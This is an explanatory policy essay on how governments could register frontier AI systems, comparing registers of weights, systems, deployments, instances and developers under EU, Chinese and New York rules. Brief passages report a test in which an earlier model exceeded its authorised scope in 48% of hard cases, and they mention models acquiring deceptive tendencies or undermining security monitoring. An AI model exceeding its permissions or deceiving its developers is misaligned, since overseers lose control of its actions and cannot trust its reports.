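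The adapter changes several things about memory at once, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a narrower experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it already uses both settings in its own products, so the result is probably closer to what customers get.

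The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes a little too far, because the newer weights clearly matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning retained, while GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at maximum effort without retained reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games.

ARC-AGI-3 also rewards memory more than most tasks do, and the gap would presumably be smaller on questions that a model can answer in one go. Skill at puzzle games isn't dangerous in itself, so Anthropic's cybersecurity results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described in the first section, are more relevant to risk.

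Some published figures describe a system that the public never uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The 48% figure is useful for comparing the two models, but a registrar who copied it into the entry for a chat app would be recording the behaviour of a different system.

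### Bills of materials and system cards

Companies can already list a program's components in a machine-readable format called a *software bill of materials*. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, companies can search their lists to see which of their products contain it. The two main formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added fields for AI and datasets in 2024. CycloneDX has fields for a model's version, file hash, architecture, training datasets and known limitations. SPDX has similar fields, plus ones for energy use and assessed safety risk.

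These formats suit the weights and any ordinary software in the scaffolding. But the first versions to cover AI had no dedicated fields for a system prompt, a tool's permissions or an inference budget. Companies could put these in the general-purpose fields, but they would probably do so in different ways, which would make their entries hard for officials to compare. A registrar would first need to standardize the names and units. For example, it could ask for the inference budget as a maximum number of tokens per task.

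Developers also publish *system cards*, which are reports on the testing and safeguards of a new release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's card, whose headings include internal deployment, biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). The card covers two models and is arranged by type of risk, which suits readers who want to know what OpenAI tested. It is much less useful for identifying a particular product, because OpenAI can't describe the prompts and tools that its customers will add later, and a card written for a launch goes out of date when the scaffolding changes.

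A registrar could combine the two by asking for a bill of materials with extra fields and test results for the exact combination listed. Even then, outsiders could not fill in everything. ARC Prize notes that it doesn't see the reasoning that OpenAI's servers preserve between requests. A customer in the same position could record that this feature is on, but not what it has stored.

### The EU's database of systems

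EU law already separates models from systems. Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes a model as an essential component of a system but not a system in itself. A model becomes a system when a company adds further components, such as a user interface. The duty to notify the Commission, described in the previous section, applies to models. The Act has a separate public database for systems, and whether a system must be registered there depends mainly on its purpose.

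The database covers high-risk systems in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, the provider must register itself and the system. Public authorities that use one must also register, and they link their entry to the provider's.

Under the Act's original 2024 text, a provider has to submit:

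- its name and contact details, and those of any representative;
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it;
- its intended purpose, and the components and functions that it supports;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it operates;
- its status (on the market, withdrawn or recalled) and the countries where it is available;
- any certificate from an outside assessor, the declaration that it complies with EU law, and the instructions for use.

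None of these fields covers the weights, the prompt or the filters. The provider describes the system's design in more detail in its technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities to inspect. This division is sensible for a public database, because a full list of components would help attackers and reveal trade secrets. However, two versions of a system with different weights could have identical public entries.

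Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. According to *Article 49, EU AI Act*, a copy of the text from before the 2026 amendments, providers leave out three of the first ten fields, including the description of how the system operates. Officials therefore get less technical information about some of the most sensitive systems than about other systems. Systems used in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

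A provider can decide that a system in one of the listed fields isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The European Commission tried to use the 2026 amendments to abolish the duty to register these systems in the database, but Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the duty remains, with simpler information requirements. The European Parliament says the simpler requirements are meant to make compliance easier and reduce costs. Keeping the duty seems right, because without it officials would have no list of the systems that providers had decided weren't high-risk.

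The amendments also postponed the main rules, which were originally due to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The database will therefore presumably hold few entries for some time.

Firm A's chat assistant and coding agent would not be in the EU database anyway, because both are general-purpose products and neither is intended for one of the listed fields. If a customer adapted the assistant to screen job applicants, the customer could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to register it. The Commission would then know about Firm A's model and one specialised use of it, but the database would have no entry for the assistant most people use.

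### Too many systems, and too many authors

Extending system registration to general-purpose products would sharply increase the number of entries. Each of a developer's customers can write a prompt, connect tools and build scaffolding, and every result is arguably a system. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the makers of the coding agent Devin were already integrating the model into their harness. OpenAI updated the harness for its own coding agent, Codex, at the same time. The new model and updated harness together made some computer tasks run 1.9 times as fast as before.

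Frieder's system also runs on Codex's software, although the model isn't OpenAI's. One company made the weights, another made the agent software, and Frieder pruned and compressed the model and added the rest. None of the three could have written a complete entry without information from the others. The AI Act assigns responsibility partly by the name on the product. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A company that only supplies someone else's system is a distributor. These definitions identify who should file, but a small provider may still need the developer to supply much of the information. The developer could help by giving each version of its model and filters a reference number that customers can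 copy into their own entries.

A register also needs a rule for when a system must be registered, and training compute is a poor basis for one here. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card. Its model has 176 billion weights. By the rule of thumb from the first section, training it with 10^26 operations would take about 95 trillion tokens, even if every weight took part in every calculation. Caputo estimates that the leading models of early 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion tokens, so this model is very unlikely to count as a frontier model in California or New York.

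Dropping the compute trigger would again leave too many systems to register. The two online competitions in the 2026 ARC Prize drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about twelve per team, according to Faisal. Hardly any of those would belong on a frontier register, but they show how often people revise their scaffolding when they have a reason to. One compromise would be to require registration only from developers and from customers with more than a certain number of users, and to accept that small systems will be missing.

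### When a changed system becomes a new one

The simplest rule is that any change creates a new system. Software could calculate a hash from the weights, prompt, tool list and settings, and file an entry whenever the hash changed. If Firm A edited the prompts of its two systems twice a week and their filters once a month, it would file 2 × (104 + 12) = 232 new entries a year. That might be acceptable for an automatic log, since nobody would have to read each entry, but the rule would not work if every entry needed new tests. Reseller C's quantised copy would also count as a third system for Firm A, because its weights file is different.

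Another approach is to list the changes that matter. A reasonable list might include:

- weights that have had further training or lost some of their parts;
- a new tool, or wider permissions for an existing one;
- the removal or weakening of a filter;
- a new way of storing memory;
- an inference budget more than, say, twice the registered maximum.

Rewording a prompt would not be on the list unless the edit removed a safety instruction. Applying this exception requires some judgement, and a bad edit could be left off the list by mistake.

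Whether the quantised copy counts depends on how the list treats weights. Firm A only stored the same numbers at lower precision, so under this list the assistant at Reseller C is not a new system and the total stays at two. Frieder's compressed model would be new, because the work included removing parts of the network and retraining it to make up for the lower precision. The distinction is easy to apply, but it relies on simple quantisation changing behaviour only slightly, and nobody would check this for Reseller C's copy.

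EU law has a version of this approach in which the provider helps write the list. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also count. If Firm A's assistant were high-risk and Firm A had assessed it at both levels of precision, the quantised copy would not be a substantial modification. Planning ahead in this way would also cover most weekly prompt edits. But a provider could describe its plans so broadly that almost no change counted as unplanned.

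The remaining option is to measure behaviour. Firm A would run the old and new versions on the same tests, and file a new entry if any score moved by more than a set margin, such as five percentage points. The tests must be large enough for a difference of that size to mean something. If each version attempts n separate tasks and succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

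√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With both rates near 50% and 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a gap of up to roughly 4.5 points could easily be chance. With 100 tasks, a gap of up to about 14 points could be chance. Testing can also be expensive. ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra cost $17,332, and one such run a week for each of two systems would cost about $1.8 million a year. Firm A could afford that, but many resellers could not.

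Under the measured rule, the quantised copy remains part of the existing system unless tests show otherwise, so the count is provisionally two. Firm A has to run these tests on the assistant exactly as Reseller C serves it. If the copy complied with 8% of dangerous requests and the original with 2%, the count would rise to three.

| Change | Any change | Listed changes | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
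| One sentence of the prompt reworded | New system | Same system | Same, unless a score moves |
| Filter removed | New system | New system | New, if the tests cover what it blocked |
| Reasoning retained between steps | New system | New system | New, if the gain is like GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Reseller C's quantised copy | New system (3 in total) | Same system (2) | Same until tests show otherwise (2) |

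The list seems the best basis for everyday filing, because a company can apply it before making a change and without paying for tests. Measurement is more useful for checking the list. For instance, if tests on a sample of quantised copies regularly showed large differences, the registrar should add quantisation to the list.

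## Registering deployments

Firm A's chat assistant runs in three places: on Firm A's own service, at Reseller B and at Reseller C. A register of systems may have a single entry for all three, so an official could look up the assistant's components but not who is running it or for whom. A register of deployments would have three entries. Each would link to the system's entry and add:

- the operator, with a contact who can stop the service;
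- where the service runs, meaning the country and the company that owns the servers;
- who can use it, and roughly how many people do;
- the dates on which it started and ended;
- the version running at any given time.

The version is the hardest of these to keep up to date, because officials need a record of past versions as well as the current one. Suppose Reseller C switches from the fine-tuned weights to the quantised copy on 3 March, and a user later complains about an answer from 2 March. If the entry gives only the current version, officials will test the wrong weights.

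An operator that tests an update on a small share of its users runs two versions in one deployment. It would have to record the version used for each request in its own logs, because dates in a register couldn't show which version a particular user had.

### China's two routes onto the register

The main current example is in China, where the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. They took effect in August 2023 and cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. That includes companies that offer a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

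The provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. It must also file changes and cancel the filing when appropriate. The Interim Measures don't specify which services have this kind of influence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 Chinese filings. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian treats the duty as covering all public-facing models.

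A company that offers its own model needs a full *filing* with the CAC. An application that directly calls an already filed model needs only a lighter *registration*, which the CAC's local offices handle. The CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for the end of 2025.

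| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed services | 748 | 1,245 | 66% |
| Registered applications | 435 | 955 | 120% |

Registered applications are growing faster than filed services, as expected when a single filed model can support many applications. In September and October, the authorities added 224 registered applications and 133 filed services.

The totals are a poor measure of how much AI is in use, though. Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, so some companies may file partly for the money. There are also clearly far more AI products than entries in the register. A CAC enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. That is over six times the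 combined total in October, although many of those products may have broken other rules, so the figure doesn't show how many were missing from the register.

### What companies submit

According to the Guangzhou industry bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, an applicant describes the company, the product and its functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and how it moderates content. It also supplies its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A full filing, unlike a registration, also needs a security assessment report.

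Applicants also give officials two kinds of test account, one with the moderation rules switched on and one without them. Other countries could usefully copy this, because officials can put the same question to both accounts and find out how much of a service's behaviour depends on its filters.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service, then sends the application to the CAC for a second review. If the provincial office rejects the application, the company must revise the documents or adjust the model and try again. According to Qian, the wait is usually two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a deployment of an existing one.

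Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that most generative AI products also need a separate filing for their algorithms. One chatbot can therefore have one entry for an algorithm and another for the service.

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* asks whether all this amounts to simple registration or a licensing system, which would let the government control which models go online. Judging by the Guangzhou guide, full filing is a licence in practice, because a company whose model fails the tests doesn't get a filing number. Hadfield also says that a draft Chinese security standard from 2024, which requires a certain percentage of correct answers to a standard set of questions, governs "licensing". But registering deployments doesn't require these tests. Another country could collect the same information about each deployment without requiring approval.

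### What a Chinese entry covers

Officials publish little of what they receive. When the CAC launched its public list in April 2024, each entry gave a model name, the company that filed, its territory and a number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*. The CAC also wants applications to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use, prominently or on the product's details page. A user with a complaint can then look up the model behind an app, even if the app has a different name.

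An entry can specify which kinds of device a service runs on. In July 2026, Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence on iPhones. By 9 November, the company had added iPads and MacBooks to the filing, according to a Phoenix Tech news report, *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Apple Intelligence was one of seven services in the July batch that run on the phone itself. One entry for such a service covers the software on every customer's phone, and officials may have no central server where they could check which version a customer has.

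Entries are much less specific about versions. Qian found that they generally name a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, "DeepSeek". Companies are supposed to file changes, but the CAC's latest notice includes only one changed filing in two months, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. It's hard to believe that only one of them changed significantly. If Reseller C were in China, an official could use the register to identify it as the operator, but not to find out which weights it was using on 2 March.

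### Firm A's five deployments under a public-services rule

Suppose the country where Firm A and its resellers operate adopts China's rules.

| Deployment | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Firm A's public assistant | Full filing |
| Firm A's public coding agent | Full filing, unless Firm A can show that it has no influence on public opinion |
| Firm A's internal coding agent | No entry |
| Assistant at Reseller B | Registration or full filing |
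| Assistant at Reseller C | Registration or full filing, depending also on whether the quantised copy counts as the filed model |

The treatment of the resellers is uncertain because they run their own copies of the weights instead of sending requests to Firm A's servers. The CAC's notice says that registration is for applications that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means", which could include running a copy. Qian's analysis counts both companies that install an unmodified open model and companies that use an API as deploying an existing model. But *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by AppInChina, a consultancy that helps companies with filing, says that an independently deployed model needs a full filing.

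The lighter route makes more sense for an independent host of unmodified weights. A full filing requires a security assessment of a model the host didn't train and details of training data it probably never saw. The host can say who it is, where its servers are, how many users it has and which filters it added, which is most of what a deployment entry needs. It could also give the hash of the weights, though officials would still have to check that it serves the model it names. If the host fine-tunes the weights, it knows something the original developer doesn't, which justifies a fuller filing.

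Hosts also have to identify themselves. Reseller B has a contract with Firm A, so Firm A could give officials Reseller B's name. But when anyone can download the weights, the developer has no list of who is running them, and a registrar would have to search for unregistered public services. The registrar could reasonably ignore hosts with only a handful of users.

A rule that covers only public services may miss the resellers if their customers are companies. If Reseller B runs the assistant only for the staff of one bank, the public can't use it. Qian notes that highly specialised services for a single company don't appear in the Chinese register. Services for users abroad are outside it too. Firm A could therefore deploy an assistant to millions of foreign users without an entry for that deployment in its home country's register.

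### Internal use

The internal coding agent is the most serious omission. The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption fits the regime's purpose, which according to Qian is to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. An agent that only fifty engineers can use won't have much effect on either. But copying the exemption in a register of frontier AI would be a mistake, because such a register has other purposes as well, and those engineers may be giving the agent access to Firm A's source code, its security systems and the training of its next model.

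A registry entry for an internal deployment can be simple. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, records who is responsible for a project and whether it is in development, being tested or already in service. If it is in service, applicants must also state whether it runs on the university's own servers or on a public cloud in China or abroad, and how people reach it. The form has separate boxes for who can use the project (only its developers, one department, the whole university or the public) and how many users are expected (fewer than 100, up to 1,000 or more than 1,000). For a project that fine-tunes an existing model, it also records that model's name, origin and any national filing number. The university can therefore link an internal tool, which the state doesn't register, to a state-registered model.

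A government could ask frontier developers for similar details about each internal deployment, plus the permissions given to the model, but the answers would be hard to check. An official can open an account with a public service and compare the service with its register entry, whereas an internal deployment may be invisible from outside the company. The registrar would depend on the company's honesty, employees who report omissions, and inspections.

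Companies that use somebody else's weights internally raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own processes should have to check the model's registration. She noted that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside her definition of frontier models, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Still, requiring an entry for every office that runs a downloaded model would add a great deal of paperwork. It seems better to start with the developers, whose internal models may be more capable than anything available to the public.

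### Registering agents so that someone can be sued

A deployment entry for Firm A's public coding agent would name Firm A, but each customer may give the agent a different job. Hadfield proposes registering autonomous agents themselves. She uses "agent" to mean an AI system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out with tools that affect the outside world, for example by sending emails or making contracts.

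Hadfield worries that people who deal with an agent may be unable to find anyone to sue. Suppose an agent that runs an online shop orders 10,000 kettles and never pays. The law might hold the agent's user responsible, but the supplier may have only an email address. If the buyer were a company, the supplier could find its address for court papers in a public record, without tracking down the shareholders. Hadfield wants agents to have the same kind of public and durable identity, linked to a person or business that is responsible for them. Legislators would decide whether that should be the user or the developer of the underlying model.

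An online marketplace could run a private registration scheme for the agents that trade on it. Hadfield objects that private schemes can only deal with relations between their own members. If a kettle sold by one of these agents injured a customer's neighbour, the neighbour would have no claim under the marketplace's rules and would need a public record.

She also thinks that legislators may eventually let agents own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names, as companies can. The register would then have to connect each agent to its assets, and an agent would need enough assets or insurance to pay a claim. As with models, she proposes that businesses check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so revoking the registration would stop them from dealing with that agent.

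The comparison with companies is helpful, but agents are much easier to copy. An agent can start fifty sub-agents to compare suppliers and shut them down an hour later, which companies don't usually do with subsidiaries. Existing login methods don't keep track of these sub-agents. OAuth, a common method, gives software a token that lets it act on a user's account without the password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token can't link an agent's actions at one company to its actions at another, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

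The simplest rule would be that one entry covers an agent and everything it starts. The kettle supplier would still find the responsible party, and the register wouldn't grow with every sub-agent. But the register would be large, because if 100,000 customers of Firm A each had their own agent, one deployment would become 100,000 entries. Requiring registration only for agents that can spend money or make contracts would exclude many of these agents and suit Hadfield's purpose, since her proposal focuses on economic transactions.

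### Identifiers for single running instances

Investigators sometimes need to know which sub-agent did the damage. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance*, which is roughly one chat session. An instance has one initial user and one context window, the text that the model can take into account at a time. If the user regenerates a response, the new response counts as another instance.

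They compare this to the tail number on an aircraft, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. An ID in their proposal has a unique string of characters plus *attributes*, which it can contain or link to. The attributes could include:

- earlier incidents involving the instance, its user or its system;
- the system card, test results and certificates;
- the system prompt and any external memory;
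- the instances that created it and the ones it has created.

The links between instances would matter most in cases like one that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign and it creates many others, each targeting one person. An investigator who finds a single manipulative message could follow the link back to the original instance and look for the rest of the campaign.

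The operator could issue the ID and sign it with a cryptographic key, so that others could check who wrote it. The signature guards against an attacker who makes up an ID and attributes it to the operator. Someone could still attach a genuine ID to a different instance, so the ID also has to be securely linked to the instance's output. Even then, the recipient has to trust the operator to have filled in the attributes honestly.

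When Reseller C's customers use the assistant, either Firm A, which built it, or Reseller C, which runs it, could issue an ID, and each knows things the other doesn't. Chan and colleagues leave chains of operators for future work. It would make sense for Reseller C to issue the ID, since it knows which copy was running, and to include a reference to Firm A's entry for the system.

### Scale, privacy and short-lived instances

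Beijing had a little over 200 filed models and 147 registered applications in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026), while its main AI companies were handling 746 million calls a day. If a typical session takes ten calls, that makes about 75 million instances a day, or 27 billion a year.

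Storing the IDs would be easy. At 1,000 bytes each, a day's worth would take up 75 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But officials could review only a tiny fraction of them, and most would describe requests for things like recipes or homework help. Nearly all the instances in a daily batch would have ended by the time it reached the registrar, so the IDs would be useful only for looking back at what had happened.

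A central store would also record who used AI and when. Chan and colleagues warn that a system prompt can contain sensitive information about the user, and that a data breach could make IDs public. They suggest showing different attributes to different people, so that, for instance, only government authorities could see a user's identity. An instance register would have to fit within limits like those in China's Interim Measures, which bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that identify a user.

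These problems are much smaller if the operator keeps the IDs and the government registers only the deployment. Officials investigating a chat log could then ask for the IDs of that session and any connected to it. The law would have to set how long operators keep the IDs, as it does for financial records. The period should probably be longer for systems with memory, because a harmful answer in June may depend on a note the system saved in March. Chan and colleagues' basic definition of an instance doesn't take memory into account.

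Independent use of open-weight models remains the weak point. Someone who runs a model on their own computer would have to issue their own IDs, and a person planning fraud could leave them out or fill them with false information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to single out particular agents and their users. Banks and other services could limit how many requests they accept from software without an ID, as Chan and colleagues suggest for financial transactions. They would still let instances without IDs use services, and recommend only limited experiments for now. Allowing access without an ID seems right for most websites, though a bank could reasonably insist on an ID from an operator it recognises before letting an agent move a large sum.

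## Registering developers

A register of developers avoids nearly all of this counting. Companies train few frontier models compared with the number of sessions they serve, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US companies are at the frontier. New York has built a register of this kind, so we can see what officials get from an entry that names only a company and what they have to look for elsewhere.

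### New York's disclosure statement

The rules are in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current *disclosure statement* on file and has paid its share of the register's costs. This applies even if only part of the activity takes place in the state, so a company that trains its models in Texas and sells access to customers in Manhattan has to file. A company that uses a model only internally, as with Firm A's coding agent, also has to file if its engineers in New York develop or operate the model.

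The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom receives inquiries from the government.

Which owners a developer must list depends on whether it or its ultimate parent is private or publicly traded. A private company lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5%, or did in the previous five years. Beneficial owners enjoy the benefits of shares even if somebody else formally holds them. A public company lists only owners of 50% or more. Most large public companies have no majority owner, so many lists would be empty. A developer that went public would tell New York much less about its ownership, although federal securities rules would make it disclose large shareholders elsewhere.

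A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. This last condition is odd because none of the listed fields identifies a model. If Firm A sold one of its models, it would have to file again but could truthfully submit the same statement.

The state could fix this without new legislation. Under section 1428, the statement must contain all the information that the responsible office requires, so the office could add a field for the name, training compute and hash of each model. This would take a company very little work, since it already knows all three or can calculate them.

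The public list of developers leaves out their contacts, but it isn't clear whether it has to include their owners, because the legislature didn't mention ownership. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but disclosure statements are not, so a journalist could presumably request the owners' names, subject to the general exceptions to such requests.

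The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The governor named its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened the registration portal seven weeks later, on 10 November. When reporters asked what the state would do about companies that didn't register, a spokesperson declined to give specifics (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A new research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

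Registered companies pay for the office in "pro rata shares". The legislature didn't specify whether the shares should be equal or proportional to something such as revenue. If running the register cost $10 million a year and eight companies had filed, each would pay $1.25 million if the shares were equal. Companies with at least $500 million in revenue can afford this. Splitting the cost would be much harder in a register of deployments, where many operators would be small.

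### Finding the models

Developers publish information about individual models in reports on their own websites at release, not in the register. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer also summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

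An official could compile a list of released models by visiting the website of each company on DIGIT's list. With ten companies, this might take an afternoon. But the required contents don't include a model's training compute, its number of weights or a hash. The official would learn that Firm A had released a model in March but couldn't tell whether a particular file was that model.

A model that Firm A never released would not have a report. Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Firm A's internal coding agent might appear in one of these summaries, but DIGIT couldn't rely on them as a list of internal models, because developers have to summarise their assessments, not name everything they run.

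New York also requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and to follow that framework. Firm A could therefore write its own rule for its weekly fine-tuning. This is better than a private judgement each week, because outsiders can criticise the rule and compare it with those of other companies. The rules won't be consistent across companies, though, unless DIGIT pushes companies to align them.

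Firm A therefore has one entry of perhaps a page, which omits its three sets of weights, two systems and five deployments. Resellers B and C have no entries because neither trained a frontier model.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would see much of this as an advantage. They want a company's characteristics to decide whether frontier rules apply, and many of those rules to concern the company's conduct. Their argument is about regulation in general rather than registers, but it is the most developed defence of treating the developer as the basic unit.

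Their first reason is that some risks don't come from any feature of a model. A developer might discover a much better way to train models and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. None of these events would make an entry for Firm A's weights less accurate.

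Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose one of a company's weaker models contains secret information about biological weapons that its most capable agent lacks. Each might look acceptable in its own tests, but the agent could become dangerous with access to the weaker model. A company might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

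Internal use raises a similar problem. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the model and partly on the company's other software, its trading strategies and its staff. Failures can also spread within the company. A model that doesn't share its developer's aims might help train the next model or monitor the company's computer security. An official who looked at one model at a time could easily miss these risks.

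Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how the US regulates banks and drugs. Regulators often focus on the financial firm as a whole, with requirements that vary by characteristics such as size, whereas the rules for pharmaceuticals start from the individual drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this makes sense because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, since the products change constantly and their safety depends on continuous work by the developer.

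This is convincing for a service like Firm A's own chat assistant, because Firm A can change the prompt or remove a filter at any moment, and its staff have to keep responding to new jailbreaks. The comparison works much less well for weights that anyone can download. Those are rather like the pill, because the developer can't alter the copies people already have. Regulators then have more reason to keep an entry for the product as well as the developer, as US regulators do for medical devices.

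A company-based law also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals, rather than at each release, on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. It would report big decisions in between. Firm A's legal duties would be the same whether it called a year of weekly fine-tunes one model or 52.

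But officials still have to know what a report is about. If Firm A reports in June that one of its models has become much better at hacking, DIGIT will want to know which one, who can use it and whether the company has since replaced it. Firm A can choose the boundaries between its models as long as it then names them consistently. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore still needs an inventory, even though it removes a legal dispute about definitions.

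They also argue that a law applying only to models with certain dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A company can't escape a rule based on its spending by declining to test its models, and a bad test result doesn't bring it under any extra law. This advantage matters because the government depends heavily on what developers find out about their own models.

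They are also sceptical of putting the duties on the companies that use AI. A customer has little chance of detecting a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Rules for users can also apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement. The bill went well beyond registration, so it isn't a strong objection to requiring a short entry for each deployment, but legislators may later attach similar duties to such an entry.

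### Revenue, spending and the companies in between

New York calls any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model a *frontier developer*, but only those with revenue above $500 million have to register. The others still publish release reports and report serious incidents, so DIGIT could receive an incident report from an unregistered company.

The revenue rule takes effect late because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 doesn't have to register until January 2028, though it may have passed the $500 million threshold by the summer of 2027. A bigger problem is that a company with a great deal of investors' money and nothing to sell yet may build a very capable model without ever reaching the threshold.

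The bill that New York's legislators passed in 2025 used a different test. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the computing to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

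Two of the state's legislators now want to return to a spending threshold. Their bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) explains that the change is meant to include well-funded companies with no public product. The bill would also require quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research is automated. That share is hard to record in an entry for a single model, since several models may share the work, but it fits in a company's file.

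Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is also based on spending. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids the delay in New York's revenue rule.

To compare the four tests, imagine Lab D, an independent company with no revenue. It spent $600 million on frontier development in 2025 and $900 million in 2026, including $300 million on computing for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

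| Trigger | Is Lab D covered in early 2027? |
|---|---|
| New York's 2025 version: more than $100 million in total on training compute | Yes |
| New York's current law: more than $500 million in revenue last year | No |
| RAISE Act 2.0: more than $1 billion in spending over three years | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion in spending last year, or planned this year | Only if it plans to spend that much in 2027 |

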